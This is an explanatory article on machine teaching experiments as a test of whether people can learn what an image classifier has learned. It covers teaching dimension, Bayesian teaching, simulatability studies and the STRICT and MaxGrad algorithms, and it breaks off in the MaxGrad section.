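# Machine teaching experiments as a test of whether people can learn what a model has learned

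## What a teaching experiment tests

In machine teaching, an algorithm chooses training examples to teach a learner a concept that the teacher already has. The learner can be another program or a person. With people, the examples are often images and the concept is a rule for sorting them into categories, such as species of butterfly or types of eye disease. Much of the work on images grew out of crowdsourcing, where researchers pay many online workers to label pictures and need to train them quickly. Some researchers have also proposed a second use, for cases where a computer model recognises a category but nobody can say how. If people can learn the same category from well-chosen examples and then sort new cases without help, this is some evidence that people can learn what the model has learned.

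Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) used the basic design in *Becoming the Expert*, where they taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell apart five kinds of butterfly. A participant who knows nothing about butterflies sees a photograph from a museum collection of British butterflies and guesses its kind by clicking one of five buttons. The program then shows the correct name and moves on to another image. After fifteen images, three of each kind, the teaching stops and she sorts fifty new ones, ten of each kind, without being told whether she is right. Later sessions used the same design with different numbers of images. Mac Aodha's 2019 slides, *Fine-Grained Recognition With Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe twenty rounds of teaching followed by twenty of testing.

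A few terms recur in all such experiments. A classifier is a program that assigns each image to a category. The target concept is the rule that the participant should learn. Here it is the experts' names for the butterflies, but it can also be a classifier's own answers, including its mistakes. The fifteen labelled images are the teaching set, and the correct name shown after each guess is the feedback. The fifty new images are the held-out test. They have to be new because people can memorise pictures. In one version of the session, Johns and colleagues kept showing participants the same few images from the centre of each category. Their scores rose during the teaching, but on new images they did worse than any other group.

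Interpreting a test score requires two baselines. The first is chance, the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 20% for five equally common kinds of butterfly and averages roughly 25% over the four sets of images that Johns and colleagues used. The second is the accuracy of people who go through the same session with images picked at random. Across the four sets, participants in this random-selection group answered 67% of the test questions correctly, and those whose images came from the best algorithm answered 73%. Most of the gain over chance therefore came from practice with labelled images and feedback, and the choice of images added six percentage points. The gain over chance is the main measure of whether a concept is learnable, and the gain over random selection measures how well the teaching algorithm works. Prior knowledge and careless clicking can distort both comparisons, so the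 researchers discarded participants who claimed even moderate familiarity with the categories or who averaged less than three seconds per test image.

Machine teaching and active learning both involve choosing examples carefully, but they differ in who learns. In machine teaching, a person learns from a program that already has the labels. An active learning program is itself the learner, and it selects the images whose labels would help it most for a person to label. This difference affects efficiency, because an active learner has to search for an answer that a teacher already has.

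### Teaching as a test of interpretability

People can benefit from a model that outperforms them by deploying it, or by studying it to extract what it has learned and acting on that knowledge themselves, which keeps the decisions in human hands. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, as a way to transfer knowledge from superhuman models to people, and points to work in which chess grandmasters studied concepts from the program AlphaZero. Such a transfer is possible only if people can learn the model's concepts. This has to be tested on people, because a developer's description of a model as interpretable does not show it.

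Examples are a natural way to try to teach people what a model has learned. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe a geologist who can sort rocks but cannot place the rule directly in a student's mind, and so has to pick informative samples. They also note that a teacher may know everything about how a rule behaves and still have no compact way to state it. A neural network fits this description fairly well, because its rule is spread across a very large number of numerical weights, but it can label as many images as it is shown.

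The idea of testing a machine's knowledge by teaching it to people is older than modern neural networks. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) later took up. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the system to teach its hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data. Michie's comparison serves a similar purpose to the random-selection baseline, since both test what the teaching adds to ordinary exposure to examples.

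Muggleton and colleagues made this criterion measurable by defining a rule's comprehensibility, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and without looking at it again. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites this definition to counter the common claim that interpretability cannot be defined mathematically. In the experiment, participants failed to learn a concept about relations between things from examples, but applied it correctly after reading a definition produced by a learning program. People can therefore fail to learn a concept from examples alone even when it is easy to understand in words.

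Work on teaching by example reached a similar idea separately. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) used human learning as a measure of interpretability. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers each saw two examples of each of ten artificial concepts. Half the workers saw examples chosen by a program trained to teach, and they learned the concepts better than the other half, who saw random examples. This tested whether the program's way of choosing examples made sense to people, a narrower question than whether people can learn a concept that a model discovered for itself. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) presented an algorithm that gives learners an explanation along with each image. The learners' scores could also be used to judge the explanations. Mac Aodha's 2019 slides include this idea only as a single line in a list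 of open questions, "Evaluation tool for interpretable machine learning".

Researchers have since mostly endorsed the idea, with some warnings. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people rules that a machine had learned for simple two-person games. People outperformed those who learned by themselves when the rules were within what they call a cognitive window, roughly the limits of what a person can take in and apply. Those taught rules outside it did significantly worse than people who had no help. An experiment without an untaught comparison group would miss this kind of harm. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned alone, people given explanations from a pipeline built on a large language model (LLM), and people given short explanations by experts. The LLM explanations were not enough to teach the skill,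 and measures of their quality poorly predicted what people learned from them.

The proposal closest to a full teaching experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical experiment in which a model teaches a person one of its own chess concepts through examples and quizzes. The person then predicts whether the concept applies to new positions, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's own judgments. If the model cannot supply judgments, they would use a practical result instead, such as whether the player's rating goes up. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that human trials are expensive and hard to replicate, and suggest using LLMs in place of human learners while a method is being developed. Given the 2025 finding about LLM explanations, replacing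 people with LLMs in the final test looks risky.

Two works from 2026 treat human performance as a standard measure. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists a controlled study of human performance as the strong form of evidence that a machine's discovery improves human understanding. He argues that a fluent explanation proves little, since an LLM can produce a persuasive account unrelated to how it reached its conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour on held-out cases with the explanation, minus the same probability without it. A prediction counts as correct under this measure if it matches the model's behaviour, even where the model is wrong.

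Support for the idea is still broader than the evidence for it. The experiments by Muggleton and by Ai used rules already written in logic, and the 2017 study used artificial concepts. A category that a neural network has learned from thousands of photographs is a harder case, because nobody has a written version of the rule to give learners.

### The teaching dimension

How many examples should it take to pass on a concept? For an idealised learner, there is an exact answer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a learner who starts with a fixed list of candidate rules, the hypothesis space, and strikes out every rule that conflicts with a labelled example. This learner never forgets an example and never makes a slip. A teaching set succeeds when only the target rule is left on the list. In symbols, for a target *c* in a hypothesis space *C*, the number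 of examples needed is

TD(*c*, *C*) = the size of the smallest teaching set *T* such that *c* is the only rule in *C* that agrees with *T*.

Goldman and Kearns call the largest of these values over all the rules in *C* the teaching dimension, so it describes the hardest rule to teach. They require the teaching set to work for any learner who stays consistent with the examples. Otherwise the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand on a code in which the choice of the first picture gives away the rule.

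Suppose 101 butterflies lie in a row from palest to darkest. The paler ones belong to one species and the darker ones to another, and the learner knows this but does not know where the change falls. It could fall in any of the 100 gaps between neighbours, so there are 100 candidate rules. A teacher who knows the answer can show the learner the two butterflies on either side of the right gap, with their species names, and these two examples rule out every other candidate.

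A learner who picks her own questions does best to ask about the middle butterfly, which removes half of the candidates, and then repeat this with the rest. Seven questions are always enough, because halving seven times can narrow up to 128 candidates to one. If she gets random examples instead, she has to wait until both butterflies next to the gap have appeared. This takes 68 examples on average if no butterfly appears twice and the gap is away from the ends of the row.

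Teaching's advantage grows as the learner needs more precision. Zhu and colleagues work out the same problem for a boundary on a continuous line. To place the boundary with an error of one part in a thousand, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples or about 10 questions of her own, but still only two examples from a teacher. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) had already used this case to show how far teaching can outdo both alternatives.

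The number of examples needed depends as much on the rules the learner is prepared to consider as on the boundary between the species. If the 101 butterflies and the boundary stay the same, but the learner thinks the second species might occupy only a stretch in the middle of the row, the two butterflies next to the boundary are no longer enough. The teacher must also show the darkest butterfly to prove that the second species runs to the end, which makes three examples. A learner who believes that any assignment of names to butterflies is possible can infer nothing about one butterfly from another, and needs to see all 101.

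Goldman and Kearns prove how sharp this dependence can be. Suppose the target rule says that all 100 photographs in a set show monarchs, and 100 rival rules each say that all but one do, with a different exception each time. The teacher has to show all 100 labelled photographs, because each one eliminates only one rival. If the "all monarchs" rule is removed from the list, each remaining rule can be taught with one example, its exception. Removing one rule therefore cuts the teaching dimension from 100 to 1.

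An experimenter does not know a human learner's hypothesis space in advance. One of the four image sets in the study by Johns and colleagues showed leaves, and each category was a genus whose species did not all look alike. Participants tended to assume that a category has one typical appearance, and they often fixed on a single species. This was the only set on which the best algorithm failed to beat random selection. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* likewise suggests that some of its participants may have done poorly because they expected the wrong kind of concept, and it leaves open how a teacher could make sure they expect the right kind.

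People also forget and misjudge what they see. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, found that teaching methods built for the error-free learner could be brittle with real workers, so they used a learner model that tolerates noise. Before choosing any examples, they also tried to establish the hypothesis space, meaning the features and rules the workers might be using.

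## Deciding which concept to teach: the true labels or the model's answers

Before choosing any examples, an experimenter has to decide whether to teach the true labels or the model's answers. Most published experiments use true labels. Johns and colleagues did so in their butterfly experiment, and *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* judged its method by how well people sorted images into the real categories. In both cases, people learned a category with an algorithm's help but did not have to reproduce a model's way of recognising it.

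Experiments with true labels can show that people can learn a category by sight, and whether an algorithm helps them. That is enough for training people to label photographs, but it is weak evidence that they can learn the model's concept, because there are often several ways to tell the same two categories apart. Suppose a model separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People who learn to recognise the animals' faces will score well on the true labels without learning anything about the model's rule.

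To test whether people can learn the rule a model has learned, the experimenter has to use the model's labels in both the training and the test. If the model labels a husky in the snow a wolf, "wolf" is the correct answer. High scores show that people can predict the model's answers, although what they have learned may be false or useless.

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems call this simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Much of the work that scores people against a model's answers comes from this field, so it often tests examples and explanations together.

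### What accuracy reveals about agreement

People can sort images nearly as accurately as the model without having learned a rule close to the model's. Suppose there are two categories and 100 test images, and the model labels 90 of them correctly and the learner 80. With only two possible answers, the learner and the model agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, so how often they agree depends on how many errors they share. They agree on 90 images if the learner mislabels all 10 images that the model mislabels, and on 70 if they share no errors.

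| Where the learner's 20 errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all 10 images the model gets wrong, and 10 others | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Independently of the model's errors | 72 | 2 | 74% | 0 |
| Only on images the model gets right | 70 | 0 | 70% | −0.15 |

The middle row uses a formula from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, for two observers with accuracies *p* and *q* who make their errors independently:

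expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that Geirhos and colleagues use to discount the overlap that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A learner with 80% accuracy could be in any of the three rows, so her accuracy isn't enough to tell whether she has learned the model's concept. A high rate of agreement can also mislead, because someone who knew the true categories perfectly but had never seen the model's labels would agree with the model on the 90% of images it gets right. The ten images the model gets wrong are more informative. The learner repeats the model's answer on all ten in the top row, two in the middle row and none in the bottom row.

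It is realistic to assume that people's errors are independent of a model's before any teaching. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen neural networks on altered pictures of everyday objects. Kappa between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. If people's errors match a model's much more closely than this after training, they have probably learned something from it, though they may still reach the same answers using a different method.

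### Bayesian teaching

One method of choosing examples, Bayesian teaching, has a history of use with the model's own labels. It assumes a learner who gives each candidate rule a degree of belief and revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule after seeing some examples. This is more forgiving than the all-or-nothing learner of Goldman and Kearns. Write P_L(θ | *D*) for the learner's belief in a rule θ after seeing a teaching set *D*. The teacher knows the target rule θ\* and works out how strongly each possible teaching set would lead the learner to believe it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of choosing a particular set:

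P_T(*D* | θ\*) = P_L(θ\* | *D*) *p*(*D*) / Σ P_L(θ\* | *D*′) *p*(*D*′)

The sum runs over all the teaching sets *D*′ that the teacher could show, and *p*(*D*) is the teacher's prior preference for set *D*. If the teacher has no preference, *p* cancels out, and the teacher picks each set in proportion to how strongly the learner would then believe in the target. Suppose there are only three possible sets, and they would raise the learner's belief in the target to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to 1.6, so the teacher shows them with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

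Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, applied this to 484 photographs of children's faces showing six emotions. They reduced each photograph to 75 numbers and trained a classifier that represents each emotion by an average face, with individual faces scattered around it. The concept to teach was the position of these averages. The learner model starts from the assumption that every category lies near the centre of all the images, and its estimate moves only part of the way towards the examples. If the categories differ from each other about as much as the faces within a category do, the estimate after *n* examples is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way from the centre to the examples' average, or three quarters of the way after three examples. The best examples therefore slightly exaggerate the category. To teach an emotion whose average lies 3 units from the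 centre, for instance, three faces should average 4 units from it.

The researchers used the classifier's labels for their examples, including its mistakes. It labelled 84 faces as fearful when only 61 were. On each of 120 trials, a Mechanical Turk worker saw a new face next to three examples of "Category A" and three of "Category B", and had to say which category a robot would choose. The workers received no feedback. The group that saw the teaching sets the formula rated highest matched the classifier's answers on 72.5% of trials, compared with 69.3% for the group that saw random sets and 66.6% for the group that saw the sets rated lowest. The trend across the groups was statistically significant but, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge, the effect was small.

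It is also unclear what the workers learned. Vong and colleagues analysed only the 88 trials on which the classifier's answer was one of the two categories on offer, and on 78 of these it was also the true emotion. Someone who recognised every emotion and ignored the robot would have agreed with it on 89% of these trials. The comparison between groups is better evidence, since only the examples differed, but clearer examples may only have made it easier to see that Category A meant anger, which people already know how to recognise. The examples also stayed on the screen and changed from trial to trial, so the experiment did not test whether people could sort new faces unaided.

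*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the overlap between true and predicted labels by using many images that the model got wrong. In the experiment, 631 people predicted how a neural network would label 150 everyday photographs, 100 of which it had mislabelled. On each trial they chose between two categories, such as barn and flagpole. Someone who always knew the right answer and assumed the network did too would match it on only 33% of trials. People who saw no explanations behaved somewhat like this, matching the network on 85% of the images it got right and 33% of those it got wrong, or 49.8% overall.

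Another group saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching, with highlights marking the parts of each image that mattered most to the network. They agreed with the network on 55.0% of trials. Their agreement rose to 44% when the network was wrong and fell to 79% when it was right. The explanations made people more willing to expect a mistake, but 44% is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights accounted for the improvement on errors. The examples chosen by Bayesian teaching did better than random ones when the network was right, but there was no significant difference when it was wrong.

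The same research group then applied the method to medicine. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in X-rays. The network estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and a short final step converts these estimates into a yes or no. The learner model had to infer this final step from only four X-rays. For each new X-ray, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of four and chose one that made the learner model almost certain to reach the network's answer.

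For each X-ray, seven radiology residents and a medical student first made their own diagnosis, then studied the four examples and predicted the network's answer. The network was wrong on half of the eight test X-rays, so a doctor who always diagnosed correctly and assumed the network did too would have predicted four of its answers correctly. The participants predicted six correctly on average, and their predictions followed the network's answers even after a statistical adjustment for their own diagnoses.

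This is encouraging, but it comes from only 64 predictions, and nobody made predictions without explanations for comparison. A more serious problem is that participants saw a map of the network's pixel-by-pixel probabilities for each X-ray before predicting. Since the network's answer depends on these probabilities, people could have worked out much of it from the map without learning a rule. In a later part of the study, participants decided whether they would certify the network for similar images, and adding the examples to the map made no reliable difference to their decisions.

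### Predicting the model without explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed their experiment to avoid this kind of leak. Participants see five images with the model's label for each and try to work out what makes the model choose each label. They then predict its labels for seven new images. They do this three times with different images, seeing fifteen training images in all. Some participants also see highlights during training, but nobody sees them during the test. The researchers never reveal the true labels, because these don't affect the score and could bias participants. Participants can still see the current round's training images during the test, so they don't have to rely on memory.

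Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person took part in only one condition. One group saw no highlights, others saw highlights produced by one of six methods, and another saw highlights unrelated to the model. These unrelated highlights were included to test whether any highlights would help by making people pay more attention, and they did not help. The researchers scored each method by its utility, the accuracy of people trained with its highlights divided by that of people trained without highlights.

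The first task used a model that separated huskies from wolves by background. The researchers chose images so that the model was right on only half of them, so recognising the animals would score only 50%. People trained without highlights averaged 61.6% over the three tests, so they had picked up a little of the model's rule from the labelled images alone. The best type of highlight raised this to 82.5%, a utility of 1.34. For a rule that people can state in a few words, such as "snow means wolf", this is strong evidence that they had learned what the model was doing.

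In the second task, people learned to predict a model that sorted leaves from two plant families. The researchers chose these families because a leaf's overall shape did not reveal which one it belonged to. People averaged 75% without highlights and between 83% and 85% with the three best methods. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to teaching people something new that a model has found, but its results are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues did not balance the model's right and wrong answers because they did not expect the workers to know any botany. If the model was right about most of the leaves, people could have scored well by learning their own way to tell the families apart.

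The last task used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes that the model often confused, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. People averaged 60% without highlights, and no method improved on this significantly. Across the three tasks, highlights helped less where the marked regions of the two categories looked alike. Highlighting a fox's ears, for example, can show people that the ears matter but not which shape to look for. How accurately the highlights reflected the model's workings had little to do with the failure.

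Several later studies have kept the basic design. *VisionLogic* (2025) trained people on 5, 10 and 15 images over three sessions, then tested them on 7 new images without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether people and language models predict a model's behavior better after reading its explanation of itself than before. Colin and colleagues had avoided showing the same people both conditions because practice alone can improve the second round of predictions. *ConSim* (2025) replaced the human learner with an LLM, which is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that LLMs can predict without using the explanations.

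In the most controlled of the recent human studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into Class A or Class B. Each line's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among random ups and downs of similar size, and a highlight showed where to look. After 20 lines with feedback, participants classified another 20 with highlights but no feedback. When the highlights were in exactly the right place, people matched the AI on an average of 69% of the test lines, though some did very well and others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When only 70% of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the real peak or valley, the average fell to 54%. A person can therefore fail to learn a model's rule from 20 examples even when the rule is simple and prior knowledge does not interfere.

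### Names, prior knowledge and the model's mistakes

The reason to use names like Category A and Category B when the model's answers are the target is that someone who reads "wolf" will look for a wolf, whatever the model responds to. Yang and colleagues compared meaningless names with real ones and found that people agreed with the network slightly more often when they saw the real names, whether the network was right or wrong. Meaningless names also don't stop people from recognising what is in the pictures, as with the children's faces. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial lines, but that wouldn't work for testing what a model has learned about real images.

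Prior knowledge can raise or lower a person's agreement with the model. Yang and colleagues had seven people other than the participants rate how familiar each pair of categories was. On familiar pairs, participants predicted the network's answers better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Johns and colleagues excluded people who already knew the categories, which works when crowdworkers classify butterflies but not when doctors read X-rays. Folke and colleagues recorded each doctor's own diagnosis first, so they could account for it in the analysis. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, like the one with huskies and wolves, offers some protection against the effect of prior knowledge, even without screening.

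If the aim is to teach the model's concept, the training set also needs conflict images, on which the model's label differs from the true one. If the set includes only images that the model labels correctly, the true rule fits them as well as the model's rule does, and learners have no reason to prefer the model's. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, such a set fails to eliminate a rival. Folke and colleagues put one false alarm and one missed case in every set of four examples. Yang and colleagues drew their examples from the named categories without seeking out the network's mistakes, which may partly explain why the examples did so little to help people predict its errors. If the aim is to teach the true categories, the experimenter should correct the labels on the conflict images or leave those images out.

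Testing people on many images that the model gets wrong makes it easier to see which rule they are following, but it can distort the overall score. The network was wrong on two thirds of the images that Yang and colleagues used. If it had been right on 90% of them, and people had predicted its correct and incorrect answers each as well as they did in the experiment, those without explanations would have agreed with it on about 80% of images and those with explanations on about 75%. Explanations would raise agreement only if the network was wrong on more than roughly 36% of the images. Experimenters should therefore report agreement separately for images the model gets right and images it gets wrong.

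## Choosing a fixed sequence of examples

Once an experimenter has settled on a target concept, the simplest way to choose the images is to work out one sequence in advance and show it to every learner, whatever answers they give. This requires a learner model, a mathematical guess at how a person changes her mind after each image. STRICT and MaxGrad, two algorithms that produce fixed sequences, use very different learner models. STRICT assumes a learner who switches between rules at random and may keep returning to a wrong one, whereas MaxGrad assumes a learner who draws the best possible conclusion from all the images she has seen.

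### A learner who jumps between rules

Singla and colleagues designed STRICT to train Mechanical Turk workers to sort photographs into two categories. They model the learner as holding one rule at a time, starting with one picked at random from the hypothesis space. She keeps her rule until a labelled image contradicts it, then picks again at random, favouring rules that fit the images so far.

To put numbers on this, they treat a rule as a function *h* that gives each image *x* a score. The sign of the score is the rule's answer, such as plus for a butterfly and minus for a moth, and its size is the rule's confidence. The correct label *y* is +1 or −1, so the product *h*(*x*)*y* is negative when the rule is wrong and strongly negative when it is confidently wrong. Each image that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's weight by

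P(*y* | *h*, *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α *h*(*x*) *y*))

A rule's weight doesn't change when it classifies an image correctly. The number α controls how much weight the learner takes from a rule that is wrong. If α is 2, a rule that is wrong with a confidence of 2 keeps about 2% of its weight, one that is wrong with a confidence of 1 keeps about 12%, and one that is wrong with a confidence of 0.1 keeps about 45%.

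If α is infinite, a single contradiction eliminates a rule permanently, as it does for the error-free learner of Goldman and Kearns. As a baseline, Singla and colleagues use a teacher designed for this kind of learner, which they call SetCover. It picks images that eliminate as many bad rules as possible, and treats a rule that is barely wrong about an image the same as one that is badly wrong.

### Picking one image at a time

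The teacher wants to bring the learner's expected error below some tolerance with as few images as possible. The expected error is the average error rate of all the rules, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Finding the smallest set of images that achieves this is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. STRICT therefore builds the sequence greedily, always adding the image that most increases

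F(*S*) = Σ [P₀(*h*) − Q(*h* | *S*)] err(*h*, *h*\*)

Here P₀(*h*) is a rule's starting weight, Q(*h* | *S*) is its remaining weight after the images in *S* are shown, and err(*h*, *h*\*) is the share of images on which it disagrees with the target *h*\*. F therefore adds up the weight that the wrong rules have lost, giving more importance to losses by rules that make more mistakes.

Suppose a learner is equally likely to start with any of three rules for telling two kinds of insect apart. The target rule makes no errors, a rule about head size mislabels 30% of images, and a rule about colour mislabels 50%. Her expected error is the average of these, 26.7%. The teacher has two images to choose from. Image A contradicts only the head-size rule, with *h*(*x*)*y* = −1, and image B contradicts only the colour rule, with *h*(*x*)*y* = −2. If α is 2, then

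F(A) = ⅓ × (1 − 0.119) × 0.3 ≈ 0.088

F(B) = ⅓ × (1 − 0.018) × 0.5 ≈ 0.164

STRICT shows image B first, which lowers the expected error to 15.3% once the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one. Starting with image A would have lowered it only to 25.3%. After both images, the expected error is 3.9%.

Greedy selection works well here because F has diminishing returns, or is "submodular", meaning that an image never adds more to F by coming later in the sequence. A second image like B would add only 0.003, because the colour rule has almost no weight left. For any objective of this kind, *k* greedy choices reach at least 63% of the highest value that any *k* images could reach, and 2*k* greedy choices reach at least 86% of it. The expected error is not submodular. In the example, image A lowers it by 1.4 percentage points if it comes first and by 11.4 if it comes after image B. Singla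 and colleagues therefore maximise F, which leaves out the rescaling.

F also gives STRICT a stopping rule. No image contradicts the target, so it keeps all of its starting weight P₀(*h*\*), and the weights of all the rules together never fall below this. It follows that

expected error ≤ (initial expected error − F(*S*)) / P₀(*h*\*)

After both images in the example, this limit is about 4.5%, a little above the calculated 3.9%. With a tolerance of 5%, STRICT would stop there.

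These calculations treat each rule's rescaled weight as the probability that the learner holds that rule. Singla and colleagues claim that this follows from their description of the learner, but it is only approximately true. It would be exact if a learner whose rule had just been contradicted kept it with a probability equal to the multiplier in the first formula. A learner who always picks again does better in this example, with an expected error of 2.1% after both images.

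Singla and colleagues also prove limits on how many images STRICT needs. One theorem compares it with the best possible teacher. To reach a tolerance ε, STRICT needs at most

OPT(P₀(*h*\*)ε/2) × log(1 / (P₀(*h*\*)ε))

images, where OPT(δ) is the smallest number with which any teacher could bring the expected error down to δ. For the three insect rules and a tolerance of 5%, this is about four times as many images as the best teacher would need to reach 0.8%.

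Another theorem covers linear rules, which separate the categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. STRICT then needs at most 8(log(2/ε))² images to reach an error of ε. This comes to about 109 images for an error of 5% and 225 for 1%, so cutting the error to a fifth only about doubles the number. The theorem assumes a large supply of images that all the rules treat alike. Its proof also depends on the target's starting weight, which the formula leaves out, so a longer list of rival rules would raise the limit. No sequence in the experiments with people had more than nine images, so these figures are mainly useful for showing how slowly the number of images grows as the allowed error shrinks.

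### Finding out which rules people use

STRICT needs a list of rules that learners might hold before it can choose examples. Singla and colleagues obtained this list differently for each of their three tasks.

In one task, workers sorted computer-drawn insects into two invented species called Weevil and Vespula. The Vespula had larger heads that contrasted more with their bodies. Because the researchers had drawn the insects, they already knew which two features mattered. Their list contained straight-line rules pointing in eight directions, to cover people who ignore a feature, take it as a sign of Vespula or take it as a sign of Weevil.

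The researchers first asked 60 workers to label the 160 teaching photographs of butterflies and moths without training. A statistical program then placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map and drew a line across it for each worker, so that the lines matched the workers' answers as closely as possible. Fifteen of these lines became the rival rules. The target was a new line that best separated the butterflies from the moths.

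The third task was to recognise the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker among two more common species. The photographs came from a collection in which Mechanical Turk workers had marked 312 attributes, such as the colour of the forehead. The researchers kept the 13 attributes that varied most between woodpecker species. They assumed workers would pay attention to one or two of these, each counting for or against the endangered species, which gives 338 possible rules. The target rule used three attributes, all counting against the endangered species: a plain breast, a plain belly and a red crown.

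STRICT's guarantees depend on the target being one of the rules the learner might adopt. Singla and colleagues ensured that their list of possible rules met this condition by adding the target to it and removing any teaching images that the target mislabelled. But adding a rule to the list does not mean that people will consider it. This problem is clearest for the woodpecker target, which is more complicated than any other rule the researchers expected people to use.

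In the insect example, if the assumption is wrong and the learner never considers the target rule, her expected error falls from 40% before teaching to about 33% after both images. The teacher's calculation gives 3.9%. More images of any kind could not bring her expected error below 30%, the error rate of the better of her two remaining rules.

This assumption is much riskier when the concept comes from a neural network. For the real photographs, Singla and colleagues built their targets from people's own labels or from attributes that people had named, so workers had a reasonable chance of learning them. A network may use features that nobody has named. If an experimenter replaced the network's concept with the closest rule built from familiar attributes, people might learn that rule perfectly without learning what the network had learned.

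### STRICT on Mechanical Turk

In each task, separate groups of workers saw sequences of different lengths chosen by STRICT, by SetCover or at random, and one group received no teaching. The sessions ran like the butterfly experiment by Johns and colleagues and ended with a test on held-out examples.

| | Insects | Butterflies and moths | Woodpeckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 780 | 300 | 520 |
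| Workers per group | 60 | about 30 | about 40 |
| Teaching images | 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 1, 5 or 9 | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |
| Test images | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| STRICT against no teaching | p < 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p < 0.001 |
| STRICT against SetCover | p = 0.05 | not reported | p = 0.002 |
| STRICT against random selection | p = 0.05 | not reported | p = 0.07 |

The group sizes for butterflies and woodpeckers assume that the researchers divided the workers evenly.

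Longer STRICT sequences led to fewer errors in all three tasks. Singla and colleagues plot error rates within 30–50% for the insects, 15–35% for butterflies and moths, and 20–50% for the woodpeckers. Even after seven examples, workers mislabelled at least three in ten of the invented insects, which differed in only two features. They did better on butterflies and moths from the start. The untaught group got no more than 35% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, which means many workers already had some idea of the difference.

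The evidence that teaching helped is much stronger than the evidence that STRICT chose better images than random selection did. STRICT had lower error curves than both baselines in all three tasks, but its advantage over random selection was of borderline statistical significance for the insects and not significant for the woodpeckers. Each comparison paired group averages by sequence length, so it used only about four pairs of numbers and could easily have missed a real difference.

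STRICT did clearly better than SetCover on the woodpeckers, perhaps because the two algorithms start with different kinds of images. SetCover assumes that people never make mistakes, so it starts with difficult images. Once every wrong rule should be eliminated under that assumption, it picks the remaining images at random. STRICT starts with easy images and moves on to harder ones without being programmed to, because an image reduces a wrong rule's weight more when the rule is confidently wrong about it. In simulations with the insects, STRICT did about as well with any α from 1 to 5 as with the learner's true value, so allowing for some error seems to matter more than knowing the exact amount. The researchers used an α of 2 for the real workers.

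STRICT's learner model leaves out forgetting, so a wrong rule that has lost weight never regains any. The model also assumes that the learner sees the same features throughout, so it can't represent someone who gradually gets better at judging the size of an insect's head. All learners share the same starting weights and the same α, and none suspects that a teacher picked the images for a reason. The order of the images doesn't affect the final weights, so the model gives no reason to expect that moving from easy to hard images improves the final results.

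### MaxGrad and the optimal learner

Wang, Nagrecha and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Gradient-Based Algorithms for Machine Teaching*, argue that models like this one underestimate people. Their learner is optimal in the machine learning sense. After each image, she adopts the rule *f* with the smallest total loss on all the labelled images she has seen. The loss on an image is a penalty that grows as the rule becomes more confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues use exp(−*y f*(*x*)), where *y* and *f*(*x*) work like the label and score in STRICT.

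Such a learner always finds the best rule by the time she has seen every labelled image the teacher has, because she then has the same evidence and reaches the same conclusion. The teacher can only help her find it with fewer images.

MaxGrad uses a neural network as a stand-in for this learner. At each step, the algorithm trains the network on the images chosen so far and then runs it on all the remaining ones. It adds the image on which the loss has the steepest slope, or gradient, to the sequence, and starts again. With two categories, it ranks the images by the square of this slope:

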